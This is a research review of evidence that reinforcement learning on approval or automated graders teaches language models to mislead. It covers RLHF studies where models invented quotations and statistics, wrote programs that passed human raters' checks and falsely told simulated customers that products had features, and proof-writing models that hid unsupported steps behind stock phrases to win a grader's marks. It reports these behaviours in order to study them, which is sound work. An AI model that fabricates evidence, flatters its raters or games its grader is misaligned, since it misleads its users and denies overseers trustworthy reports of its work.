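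Wen and colleagues then showed answers from before and after reinforcement learning to new raters, without saying which was which. On the reading questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. On the programming questions, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per question and could run their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct judgements. The false-positive rate below covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it measures how convincing the wrong answers were rather than how many there were.

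| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Raters' false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The false-positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points for programming. Raters used the full three minutes for reading both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so laziness doesn't explain the rise. The rise was also widespread, with error rates increasing for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the experiment. The programming result is the least secure statistically, with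 ten raters and a p-value of 0.049.

In a control experiment that rewarded actual correctness, correctness rose and the false-positive rate increased much less than before. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the effect, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The comparison is imperfect for the reading task, because the control rewarded only the choice of answer and gave the model no reason to improve its arguments. Many raters found those arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure.

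### What the convincing errors looked like

The model already made up evidence for wrong answers before reinforcement learning, but some of it was nonsense or irrelevant to the answer. After training, the made-up evidence was more convincing. To defend a wrong answer about open-access publishing, the trained model produced what looked like quotations from the passage, with named researchers and economic statistics. The rater agreed with the answer and cited the statistics. In other cases, the model picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong choice, which could mislead even a rater who looked them up.

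The arguments also became more consistent. Before training, the model might begin by defending answer A and end by defending B, which is easy to spot. After training, it stuck to one answer, and its mistakes about cause and effect were subtler. Klowden and Tao have a similar worry about AI mathematics, that readers can no longer tell from how an argument looks that something is wrong with it.

In programming, wrong solutions written before training typically failed the first test a rater tried. After training, some passed every test the raters wrote, even though those tests played no part in the reward. In one case, the rater accepted the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, but rejected the earlier model's program, which passed 58.3%. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters relied more on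 testing than on reading. These programs had fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

### Faults in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026 blog track) that much of this may come from faults in the training set-up. They reran the original code because they wanted to build on the work, and the reading model they trained gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

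They found two causes for concern in the reading task. The first is that neither reward model received the passage. Their input was only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones and could reward an argument only for sounding right.

The policy was also short of information. The code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, and when Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough to settle the question. Without that information, a model can mostly only guess and then make the guess sound good. The policy's accuracy on these two-choice questions fits this explanation, at about 52% before reinforcement learning and 50% after.

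The faults in the programming task were milder. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have favoured the dense style that raters found hard to read. The critics say in a December 2025 forum version of their critique that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. In the control experiment, rewarding real correctness had a much smaller effect on raters, which also counts against that explanation, provided the control used the same limits.

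### The rerun

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments, the reading experiment with the general reward model. With roughly the original set-up, reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as before. They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, which required a newer policy, Llama-3.1-8B, that could handle longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of after, and rewrote the reward model's instructions so that it would check whether quotations came from the passage. With these changes, reward and accuracy both rose, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%.

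To see which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues put the missing-text faults back and kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage clearly accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy didn't fall, so the original pattern had disappeared even with the faults in place. This run doesn't support their claim elsewhere that the reward hacking was entirely due to the missing text. The change of model or instructions must have played some part.

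They also count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls as the reward rises. This excludes runs where accuracy stays flat near chance while the reward climbs, though the policy in those runs may still be learning to argue more persuasively for its guesses. Wen and colleagues also reported flat accuracy.

The rerun shows that a model with the relevant facts can learn to be right more often, but because it had no human raters, it doesn't show whether the remaining wrong answers become easier or harder to spot. Chandna and colleagues argue, reasonably, that a model probably has to fool the reward model before it can fool people. But a model can become more accurate while its remaining mistakes become more polished.

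They agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, calling this "clearly true" in theory. They say it has also happened in commercial systems, although those were trained on feedback from users rather than paid raters. But they argue that the experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF, and they think the reported effect is probably much too large.

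### The original researchers' reply

Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because they were building a "model organism", a model that researchers give a fault to study it. They wanted to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long article. They add that they never prompted the model to deceive anyone or rewarded deception directly, and that cutting long texts is common outside the richest laboratories.

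The point about time is fair, since a passage of 5,000 tokens runs to several thousand words, more than most people can read in three minutes. But a hurried rater can still look up a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. In the earlier research that Wen and colleagues cite as a precedent, judges without the full text had other help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

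The reply also fits poorly with the paper, which describes its method as a "standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasts it with work that provokes bad behaviour on purpose. A table in the paper's appendix omits the passage from the inputs of both the reward model and the policy. Since the policy did get part of the passage, readers couldn't have spotted the problem from the table. The reading result is best taken as evidence of what happens when neither the policy nor the reward model has access to the facts.

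### When the model has the facts

Other experiments avoid part of this problem by giving the model the information it needs to answer honestly. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models as shopping assistants. The assistant saw a table of each product's features, while the customer saw at most the price. A larger language model played the customer, decided what to buy, and judged the service.

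The researchers also scored the purchase. Buying nothing scored 0, buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable one. When the customer gave feedback right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the average purchase score fell below zero. One assistant said that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the customer learned how the purchase had turned out before giving feedback, satisfaction and purchase scores both improved.

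Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined what such assistants say about the cheapest product in each scenario, varying what the assistant's table showed about the feature the customer wanted. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, a Llama-3-8B assistant claimed it had the feature 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the table left the feature unspecified, false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These estimates suggested that the model could still tell what was true but had become less likely to report it.

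Compared with the reading task, this is better evidence that a policy can learn to mislead when it could have been accurate. Its main weakness is that the feedback came from language models rather than people. It is also an extreme case, because the customer couldn't check anything before giving feedback. In a study reported in *RLHS*, human participants were more satisfied and made better purchases with the assistants trained on delayed feedback, but they didn't provide the training reward.

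Experiments show that people are receptive to agreeable wrong answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants read about a conflict in which most people would have blamed them, followed by an AI reply. Those whose reply endorsed their behaviour rated themselves as more in the right than those whose reply agreed with the majority. The effect was about half as large, but still clear, when 800 people discussed conflicts from their own lives with a live model. The researchers compared replies rather than training methods, so their results can't show that RLHF produces such answers, but they do suggest why a reward based on people's immediate reactions might favour them.

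### How large is the effect?

Both sides of the dispute accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to look correct, and the shopping experiments show a policy responding to it. The size of the effect in realistic training is unsettled. The programming result is the strongest evidence from human raters, because people really do use incomplete checks like its two easy tests. But it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and ten student raters.

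The reading experiments also measured different things. Wen and colleagues measured how convincing wrong answers are, while Chandna and colleagues measured how often answers are wrong. The number of errors that get past raters depends on both. Suppose, for illustration, that accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as in the rerun, while the raters' false-positive rate rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original. Raters would then approve wrong answers on about 20% of all questions, down from 24%, even though they would be much worse at catching any particular error.

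## Does rewarding only the final answer teach sound reasoning?

Checking the final answer against a key ensures that a wrong answer earns no reward, however persuasive it is. But a right answer reached through flawed reasoning still earns the full reward. Even so, sound reasoning may become more common as a by-product, because it is usually the most reliable way to get answers right.

### Wrong steps in grade-school problems

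Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. In the outcome-based method, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it to imitate those that reached the right answer, for up to five rounds. In the simplest process-based method, it imitated human-written solutions.

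At test time the model again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one to submit. For each model, annotators then looked for wrong steps in 200 solutions that had reached the right answer.

| Training | Solution picked by | Right answers with a wrong step | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers | Vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Imitated human solutions | Vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
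| Imitated, then rewarded for right answers | Vote | 12.1% | 20.2% |
| Rewarded for right answers | Reward model | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Imitated, then rewarded for right answers | Reward model | 3.7% | 14.2% |
| Rewarded with the reward model's score | Reward model | 5.5% | 13.8% |

When answers were chosen by voting, the model rewarded for right answers and the model trained to imitate people had similar rates of wrong answers, but the rewarded model had more wrong steps behind its right answers. The size of the difference is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The rewarded model's rate of 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to see an error, and 31.7% if one was enough. There is also no figure for the model before training, so it's unclear whether the reward made the steps worse or just failed to fix them. In the model that had first imitated people, rewarding right answers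 hardly changed the rate of wrong steps.

The reward model in the table was trained only on whether each solution ended in the right answer. Even so, its scores for individual steps agreed better with the annotators' judgements of those steps than with the final outcomes. Using its score as the reward cut wrong steps from 12.4% to 5.5%. This is likely because wrong steps in these problems usually lead to wrong answers, so a model can't predict wrong answers well without learning to spot wrong steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be particular to this dataset.

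### Why right answers tend to favour sound reasoning

The same link between steps and answers is the basis of a theorem about GRPO by Xumeng Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. (They are a different group from the Wen and colleagues who tested human raters.) Let p be the share of attempts with correct reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning reaches the right answer, and β the chance that incorrect reasoning does. The theorem assumes that

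α > β.

The researchers call this the *Logic Prior*, because they believe that models pick up enough logic from ordinary text to make it true. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is

μ = pα + (1 − p)β.

GRPO subtracts this mean and divides by the standard deviation σ. In a large group of responses, the average advantages are therefore

- correct reasoning: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
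- incorrect reasoning: (β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ

Although the verifier checks only the final answer, correct reasoning receives a positive advantage on average and incorrect reasoning a negative one. Xumeng Wen and colleagues conclude that training makes correct reasoning steadily more common.

The strength of the assumption depends on what counts as correct reasoning. The paper defines it as the necessary and accurate logic that leads to the right answer, so α is close to 1 almost by definition. The assumption then requires little more than that flawed reasoning sometimes leads to a wrong answer.

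The assumption that correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning is stronger when applied to single steps. A model might take the right first step in a long calculation but usually make a mistake later, while a crude shortcut gets the answer more often. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that outcome rewards lead to the correct chain of thought when the problem's structure meets a certain condition. If the starting model is poor, though, correct steps may lead to right answers too rarely, and training can settle on worse reasoning. Xumeng Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail, in which case training may reinforce a model's existing biases.

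### Evidence from a 32-billion-parameter model

An earlier study by Yue and colleagues found that models without RLVR catch up with trained ones if both get enough attempts at each problem. They took this to mean that training only makes existing solutions more frequent. Xumeng Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the untrained models' correct answers were lucky.

One example is an AIME problem about rhombuses with corners on a hyperbola. It asks for the greatest number that is less than BD², the square of the diagonal BD, for every such rhombus. The untrained model assumed the rhombus was a square, which would make BD² equal to 960. It then gave a corner the wrong coordinates, which halved the result to 480, the right answer.

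Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts only responses with both a right answer and correct reasoning. If D of the G responses to a prompt qualify, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that K responses drawn from the G include none that qualify. Ordinary Pass@K uses the same formula with D replaced by the number of right answers. In the hypothetical group of 16 remainder proofs, eight reached the right answer but only three were sound, so Pass@4 is 96% and CoT-Pass@4 is 61%.

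The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up on Pass@K, as Yue and co-workers had found, but the RLVR-trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The gap was smaller on two easier problem sets, and RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics questions.

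RLVR also gave no clear advantage in mathematics at large K to a 7-billion-parameter model that was already trained on a stronger model's solutions. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) emphasised the gain "for all values of K" in an earlier version of the paper, without noting these exceptions.

They then repeated the training to see when the reasoning improved. The share of right answers with sound reasoning began to rise early and kept rising. But after 400 steps, the median share was only about 0.7 on questions that the model answered correctly almost every time. With GRPO, the model learns nothing more from a question once every response to it is right, so any flawed reasoning left at that point stays.

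All these results depend on another language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which checked the reasoning in each solution three times. The researchers reported results for solutions that passed at least one check, at least two, and all three. If a flawed solution passes one check with probability f, it passes three independent checks with probability f³. But checks by the same model aren't independent, and a flaw that it can't detect may get through every time.

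The researchers checked many verdicts by hand, including cases where the judge had rejected every right answer to a problem. They also mention that the model may only have learned to write reasoning in which this judge finds no errors, which is a weaker claim than that the reasoning is sound. However, the judge's verdicts played no part in the reward, so training did not directly reward the model for fooling it.

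In a further test that relied less on the judge, the researchers trained fresh copies of Qwen2.5-32B on solutions from different stages of RLVR and gave the copies AIME problems. Copies trained on solutions from later stages scored higher, even when the judge had found errors in those solutions. A copy trained on the fully trained model's solutions did almost as well as that model. So the later reasoning contained something useful, but the test counted only right answers, so it can't show that the steps were valid. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from information in the reward, since some models have improved at mathematics after training on random rewards.

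### Miracle steps

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report less favourable results for a smaller model in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 mathematics problems with an outcome reward and studied how it reached its right answers.

A *miracle step* is a jump to a correct result without a valid derivation. In one problem, the model had to find every pair of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfies a given equation. It tried two pairs, and each led to a contradiction. It then proposed the right answer, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without explaining how it got there. It checked the equation only for n = 1 and gave a faulty argument that no other pair works.

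Four annotators reviewed solutions to 170 questions, with four solutions per question, and sorted the flaws behind right answers into six types.

| Type of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored condition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then stating a rule for all n | 21 |
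| Miracle step | Writing the correct x = 1003 after some confused steps | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. If a solution doesn't check that x isn't zero, a reader can often add the check in one line, but a miracle step may leave out the whole proof.

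On AIME 2024, the model found the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on about 58% of the problems (Standard Pass@1024). On 26.7% of the problems, at least one attempt had both the right answer and reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted (Verified Pass@1024). The first figure is weak evidence of ability, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

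Gemini was also a strict grader. People labelled 388 of the right-answer solutions it rejected and considered 93 of them sound, so the human labels are a better guide to how common the problem is. By those labels, 152 of 403 right answers from this model, or 38%, had flawed reasoning.

Mang and colleagues investigated where miracle steps come from by making the model answer without any reasoning and collecting its 64 most probable answers to each question. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of questions, depending on the problem set. On AIME, 64 different random guesses would include it only 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of the questions where it had used a miracle step, compared with 63% of those where its reasoning had another kind of flaw.

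The researchers suspect that the model had memorised some answers from its original training text and jumped to them when a derivation went wrong, though they acknowledge that this evidence is only a correlation. If they are right, the reward didn't create this shortcut, but the model still received full reward for answers it reached that way.

Stronger models had the same problem on 32 questions that the researchers chose because the small model's reasoning was unsound whenever it answered them correctly. As of September 2025, annotators found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The o4-mini result may be partly due to its very short solutions, which were hard to assess.

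#### What the rubric reward changed

Mang and colleagues then replaced the answer comparison with a reward for the whole solution. Gemini wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each problem to catch the six types of flaw, and used it to score sample solutions. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model to reproduce those scores and used its score as the reward. Among solutions with right answers, 98.2% of those that scored 0 were unsound, but so were 17.6% of those that scored 10.

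Verified Pass@1024 on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and cases of ignored conditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer derivations with more chances to make a mistake.

These counts probably overstate the new reward's benefit. They leave out solutions that Gemini gave full marks, so they likely miss more of the flawed solutions from a model trained to score well on Gemini's marking schemes. The human labels show a smaller change, with flaws in 153 of 457 right answers from the rubric-trained model (33%) compared with 38% before. That comparison is also inexact, because the rubric-trained model solved more problems and the additional ones may have been harder. The rubric reward clearly increased the number of sound solutions, but there is weaker evidence that it made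 right answers much more trustworthy.

### A calculation that fits both results

Suppose 40% of a model's attempts use correct reasoning. Correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time, and incorrect reasoning 30%. The mean reward is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54.

| Reasoning | Answer | Share of attempts | Reward minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right | 36% | +0.46 |
| Correct | Wrong | 4% | −0.54 |
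| Incorrect | Right | 18% | +0.46 |
| Incorrect | Wrong | 42% | −0.54 |

On average, correct reasoning gains 0.36 and incorrect reasoning loses 0.24, consistent with the theorem. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, about 0.5 here, which roughly doubles each gain and loss. But a correct answer reached through unsound reasoning still gets +0.46, the same as one reached through sound reasoning, and a third of the rewarded attempts are unsound.

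Both groups' findings could be true of this model. Xumeng Wen and colleagues followed the reasoning through training and saw it improve. Mang and colleagues looked at correct answers after training and found that the reasoning behind many of them was unsound. They compared two training methods rather than one model before and after training, so their results don't show that the outcome reward made the reasoning worse.

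If training removes all the wrong answers but leaves the mixture of right ones unchanged, as at the weak-penalty optimum described earlier, correct reasoning rises from 40% of attempts to 67%. Incorrect reasoning that reaches the right answer also rises, from 18% to 33%, while incorrect reasoning that reaches the wrong answer disappears. The final 67% is close to the median of 0.7 that Xumeng Wen and colleagues measured, although the starting numbers are invented.

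Xumeng Wen and colleagues expect β, the rate at which incorrect reasoning reaches the right answer, to fall during training. In this calculation it rises from 0.3 to 1, because the only incorrect reasoning left is the kind that always reaches the right answer. Correct reasoning then has no advantage, and training stops with a third of the solutions still unsound.

The theorem's last step is that correct reasoning must become more common if its average advantage is positive, but the three-response policy discussed earlier is a counterexample. Its correct response represents a sound solution, its accepted error an unsound solution with the right answer, and its rejected response an unsound solution with the wrong answer. In the run that starts with probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, α stays above β throughout, but the unsound solutions, which are more common at the start, eventually replace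 the sound ones.

Unsound reasoning should therefore be more likely to survive training the more reliably it gets the right answer. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the right answer, but the same method works for very few fractions, so training on many problems should discourage it. Forgetting to check that x isn't zero rarely leads to a wrong answer, which may be why ignored conditions were the most common flaw in the human review. A memorised answer is right every time its training problem appears, so it is always rewarded even though it doesn't help with new problems.

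### From right answers to full proofs

Asking models for proofs made the difference between right answers and sound reasoning much more visible. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of their release. At the time, leading models did about as well as top human contestants on AIME, where only the final answer counts. The USAMO gives up to seven points for each full written solution. Each model made four attempts at every problem, and two experienced olympiad competitors graded each solution.

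Seven of the eleven models, including OpenAI's o1-pro and o3-mini and the original DeepSeek-R1, scored below 5%. Only one of these seven models' 168 solutions received full marks. The other four models scored between 19% and 30%, with most of their points coming from the two easiest problems. Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models' outputs almost always presented the problem as solved. The only notable exceptions were two o3 outputs stating that the model couldn't give a rigorous solution.

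Some of the mistakes seem to come from training on final answers. Many models put a final answer in a box, the usual format for automatic checking, even when the problem required only a proof. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfies the conditions, then rejected this result and boxed the single number 2. Models also often checked a pattern in small cases and claimed it held in general, which is a good way to find a numerical answer but doesn't prove the general claim.

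Petrov and colleagues attribute the boxing of answers to training methods such as GRPO, which is plausible because the reward requires that format. The case that training also causes models to generalise from small cases is weaker, because people do this too and the researchers didn't test the models before reinforcement learning. Low scores alone aren't evidence that the reward harmed the reasoning, since the problems were also harder than those in AIME.

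Van Doorn (2025) started a discussion of the results in *Proof or Bluff* on a forum for users of Lean. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard argued there that questions with numerical answers overstate models' mathematical ability, because guessing a number is far easier than deriving it rigorously. Others reported that models couldn't prove a standard textbook theorem about metric spaces. Gemini 2.5 gave a circular argument, deducing the theorem from a second true theorem and then using the first to prove the second. Within about two weeks, participants reported that the newly released o4-mini could prove the textbook theorem.

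Scores on full proofs have since risen sharply. Later in 2025, *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions, still reported scores below 40% on the proofs of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. But Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that experimental models that reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad solved all three problems at the second-highest difficulty level it discusses, in a single attempt.

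On the 2026 USAMO, MathArena gave GPT-5.4 a score of 95.24%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%, according to Enterprise DNA, a data-training company. Three language models graded those solutions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable with the 2025 scores, which humans graded. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) reports that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, in May 2026.

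Language models' proof scores have risen since early 2025, so the low scores then did not reflect a lasting limit on what the models can prove. But the rise doesn't show that rewarding final answers was enough, because training methods have changed too. DeepSeekMath-V2, for example, was rewarded for the quality of its proofs.

### Does the written reasoning describe the computation?

Even a valid chain of thought may not describe how the model found its answer. An outcome reward depends only on the answer, not on the computation that produced it or the text before it. This matters less to someone reading a proof, who can check the written argument without knowing where it came from, than to someone who wants to predict what the model will do on another problem.

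Quanta Magazine describes several experiments on how a model's written reasoning affects its answers. In 2024, researchers at New York University showed that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought, so extra text can help a model even if the text is meaningless. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University found that replacing correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text didn't reduce performance on a formal reasoning task. Another 2025 study found that between 30% and 60% of the steps written by leading open models had very little effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

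Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, said he doubts that reinforcement learning encourages models to describe their computations faithfully. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed critical papers from the summer of 2025, saying the results of one by Apple came from a training quirk that newer models don't have. His objection to the Apple paper concerns its claim that models fail on harder puzzles, not whether their written reasoning matches their computation.

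In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how outcome training affects the connection between a model's reasoning and its answer. They cut the reasoning short at every possible point, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability it gave its final answer with the probability after the full reasoning. If these probabilities are nearly the same from the start, the model had settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. They also tested whether another model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the same answer when it saw only the reasoning as when it also saw the question.

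Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on each of 40 tasks, many of them puzzles or operations on grids of numbers. Accuracy generally improved, but on 19 tasks the reasoning had less effect on the answer after training. On 17, GPT-4o-mini was less able to work out an answer from the trained model's reasoning alone. On one grid-transformation task, the model got better while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan that never showed the intermediate grids.

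On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as one trained to reason first. Where either measure was high, the model that reasoned first was 18 percentage points more accurate. So the model seems to have stopped relying on written reasoning mainly where it didn't need it. The models were small and the tasks were short, so the results may not carry over to long proofs that a model can't work out without writing.

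Two changes to training improved the reasoning. For eight tasks with low scores on both measures, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on 64 worked explanations per task from a stronger model, without the final answers. After reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning affected its answers much more, and its accuracy was higher. Adding either measure to the reward also improved the reasoning, and accuracy was about the same as with the outcome reward alone.

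## What happens when a language model grades the proofs?

When the task is to prove a given statement, comparing final answers doesn't help, because sound and unsound attempts end with the same conclusion. There is also no test suite to run. A developer may have a reference solution, but a valid proof can take a different route, so requiring a match would reject valid proofs. The grader has to read the argument, and people are too slow to do this during training. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model to write olympiad proofs in batches of 2,048 attempts, each of which needed a mark.

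Developers therefore give the job to a grader model. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) prints the instructions for one, which follow the marking scale of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A complete and rigorous proof gets 7 points. An almost correct proof with small gaps gets 6, unless it skips a major component. Substantial progress of a kind named in the marking guidelines gets 1, and anything else gets 0. The faulty induction about powers of ten deserves 0 on this scale because its gap can't be repaired without a different argument, but whether it gets 0 depends on the grader noticing the gap.

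### A training run with one grader

While developing its M2 series of models, the Chinese company MiniMax had a single language model mark each proof against a single rubric, and trained the policy on the marks (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *MaxProof*). The training score rose, but so did several other things. The figures below come from a company post about the same work, also titled *MaxProof*.

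| | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the visible proof | about 3,500 characters | about 10,000 characters |
| Opens with "To prove" or "To solve" | about 80% | about 10% |
| Opens with "We are given" | about 10% | about 90% |
| High training score but low independent score | 2.9% | 8.0% |

Most proofs also came to share one layout, with numbered step headings, a "Verification" section and a final-answer block. The share was 70% to 80% according to the post, and more than 80% according to one passage in the paper. The model used this layout even where the layout made no mathematical sense. Phrases such as "it can be shown" and "after simplification" began to appear exactly where the hard part of the argument should have been.

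Longer proofs and numbered headings aren't errors, and a model that learns to explain itself more fully would produce both. The last row of the table is better evidence of harm. It gives the share of all samples that scored at least 0.7 out of 1 in training but at most 0.3 with a separate scorer. MiniMax calls this the false-positive rate, although that term usually means a share of only the wrong responses. Correct proofs may also have become more common, as in the early part of the three-response run.

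Chen and colleagues also took 30 proofs with perfect training scores from steps 200 to 250 and gave them to another judge, which graded 5 as correct, 15 as partly correct and 10 as incorrect. The average score was 0.99 from the training grader and 0.55 from the new judge. If the correct proofs scored 1 and the incorrect ones about 0.1, as in the published examples, the partly correct ones must have averaged about 0.7, so many of them were probably sound in outline with something missing.

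The 33% and the 8% are compatible because the 8% is a share of all samples. If a quarter of the samples earned full marks and a third of those were wrong, wrong proofs with full marks would make up about 8% of all samples. With only 30 proofs, the true share of correct ones could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%. All 30 also come from late in the run, so they can't show how reliable full marks were at the start.

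### A skipped step that hides a false claim

One of the published examples answers a problem from a 2010 Russian olympiad. A positive integer n is "unlucky" if there are no integers x and y greater than 1 with

n = (x² − 1)/(y² − 1).

The response concludes that there are infinitely many unlucky numbers, which is the right answer according to *Решения задач*, the All-Russian Mathematical Olympiad's official solutions. The response got a perfect training score.

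When n is not a square, the response relies on a standard technique for Pell equations (equations of the form a² − nb² = 1) to produce suitable x and y, but doesn't carry it out. A reader who knows the technique can fill in the missing step in one line. If a² − nb² = 1 with a and b positive, then x = a + nb and y = a + b work.

The response then claims that every odd square from 9 upwards is unlucky. It writes n = m², assumes that a solution exists, and says that substituting and simplifying "leads to contradictions unless y = 1". It shows no contradiction, and for some odd squares there isn't one. The number 225 is 15², and

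(26² − 1)/(2² − 1) = 675/3 = 225.

The official solution proves a narrower claim, considering only n = p² for an odd prime p, which still gives infinitely many numbers. If p²(y² − 1) = (x − 1)(x + 1), then p divides exactly one of the factors on the right, because they differ by 2, so p² must divide that factor. That means x = kp² − 1 or x = kp² + 1 for some positive integer k. In the first case y² = k²p² − 2k + 1, which lies strictly between (kp − 1)² and (kp)², so it can't be a square. The second case is similar.

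The argument fails at the step about the factors when 15 replaces the prime. For x = 26, the factors are 27 and 25. The first is divisible by 9 and the second by 25, but neither is divisible by 225. The phrase in the response covers the only step that depends on m being prime, so a grader that accepts the phrase can't discover that the claim is false.

### One extra coin

Another example is Problem 5 of the 2010 IMO. Six boxes in a row hold one coin each. A type 1 move takes a coin from one of the first five boxes and puts two coins in the next box. A type 2 move takes a coin from one of the first four boxes and swaps the contents of the two boxes after it. Can a sequence of moves empty the first five boxes and leave exactly 2010^(2010^2010) coins in the last?

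The response assigns each coin a value based on its box: 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, from first to last. The total starts at 63. Type 1 moves don't change it, because the two coins added to the next box are worth the same as the one removed. Type 2 moves can raise or lower it. So far this is correct and useful.

The response then asserts that the boxes can reach the state (0, 0, 0, 1, 18, 23), where a type 2 move raises the total from 63 to 64. It concludes from this that the total can reach any large number. It looks for remainders that would make the target impossible, finds none, and answers yes.

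The asserted state can be reached by type 1 moves alone, although the response doesn't show this. The argument fails after the next move, a type 2 move that uses up the coin in the fourth box and leaves (0, 0, 0, 0, 23, 18). Another type 2 move would need a coin in one of the first four boxes, which are all empty, so the total can't rise above 64. A step that adds one coin's value once can't necessarily be repeated, and the main difficulty of the problem is getting an enormous number from very few coins on the left.

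Zantema (2011), who proposed the problem, gives a proof that handles this in *A problem from IMO 2010*. He first collects seven coins in the third box and empties the others. He then converts those seven into a number of coins in the fourth box equal to a tower of seven 2s (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on), which is more than the target. Because the last two boxes are empty, a type 2 move just discards a coin from the fourth box. He discards coins until a quarter of the target remains, then doubles the number twice with type 1 moves.

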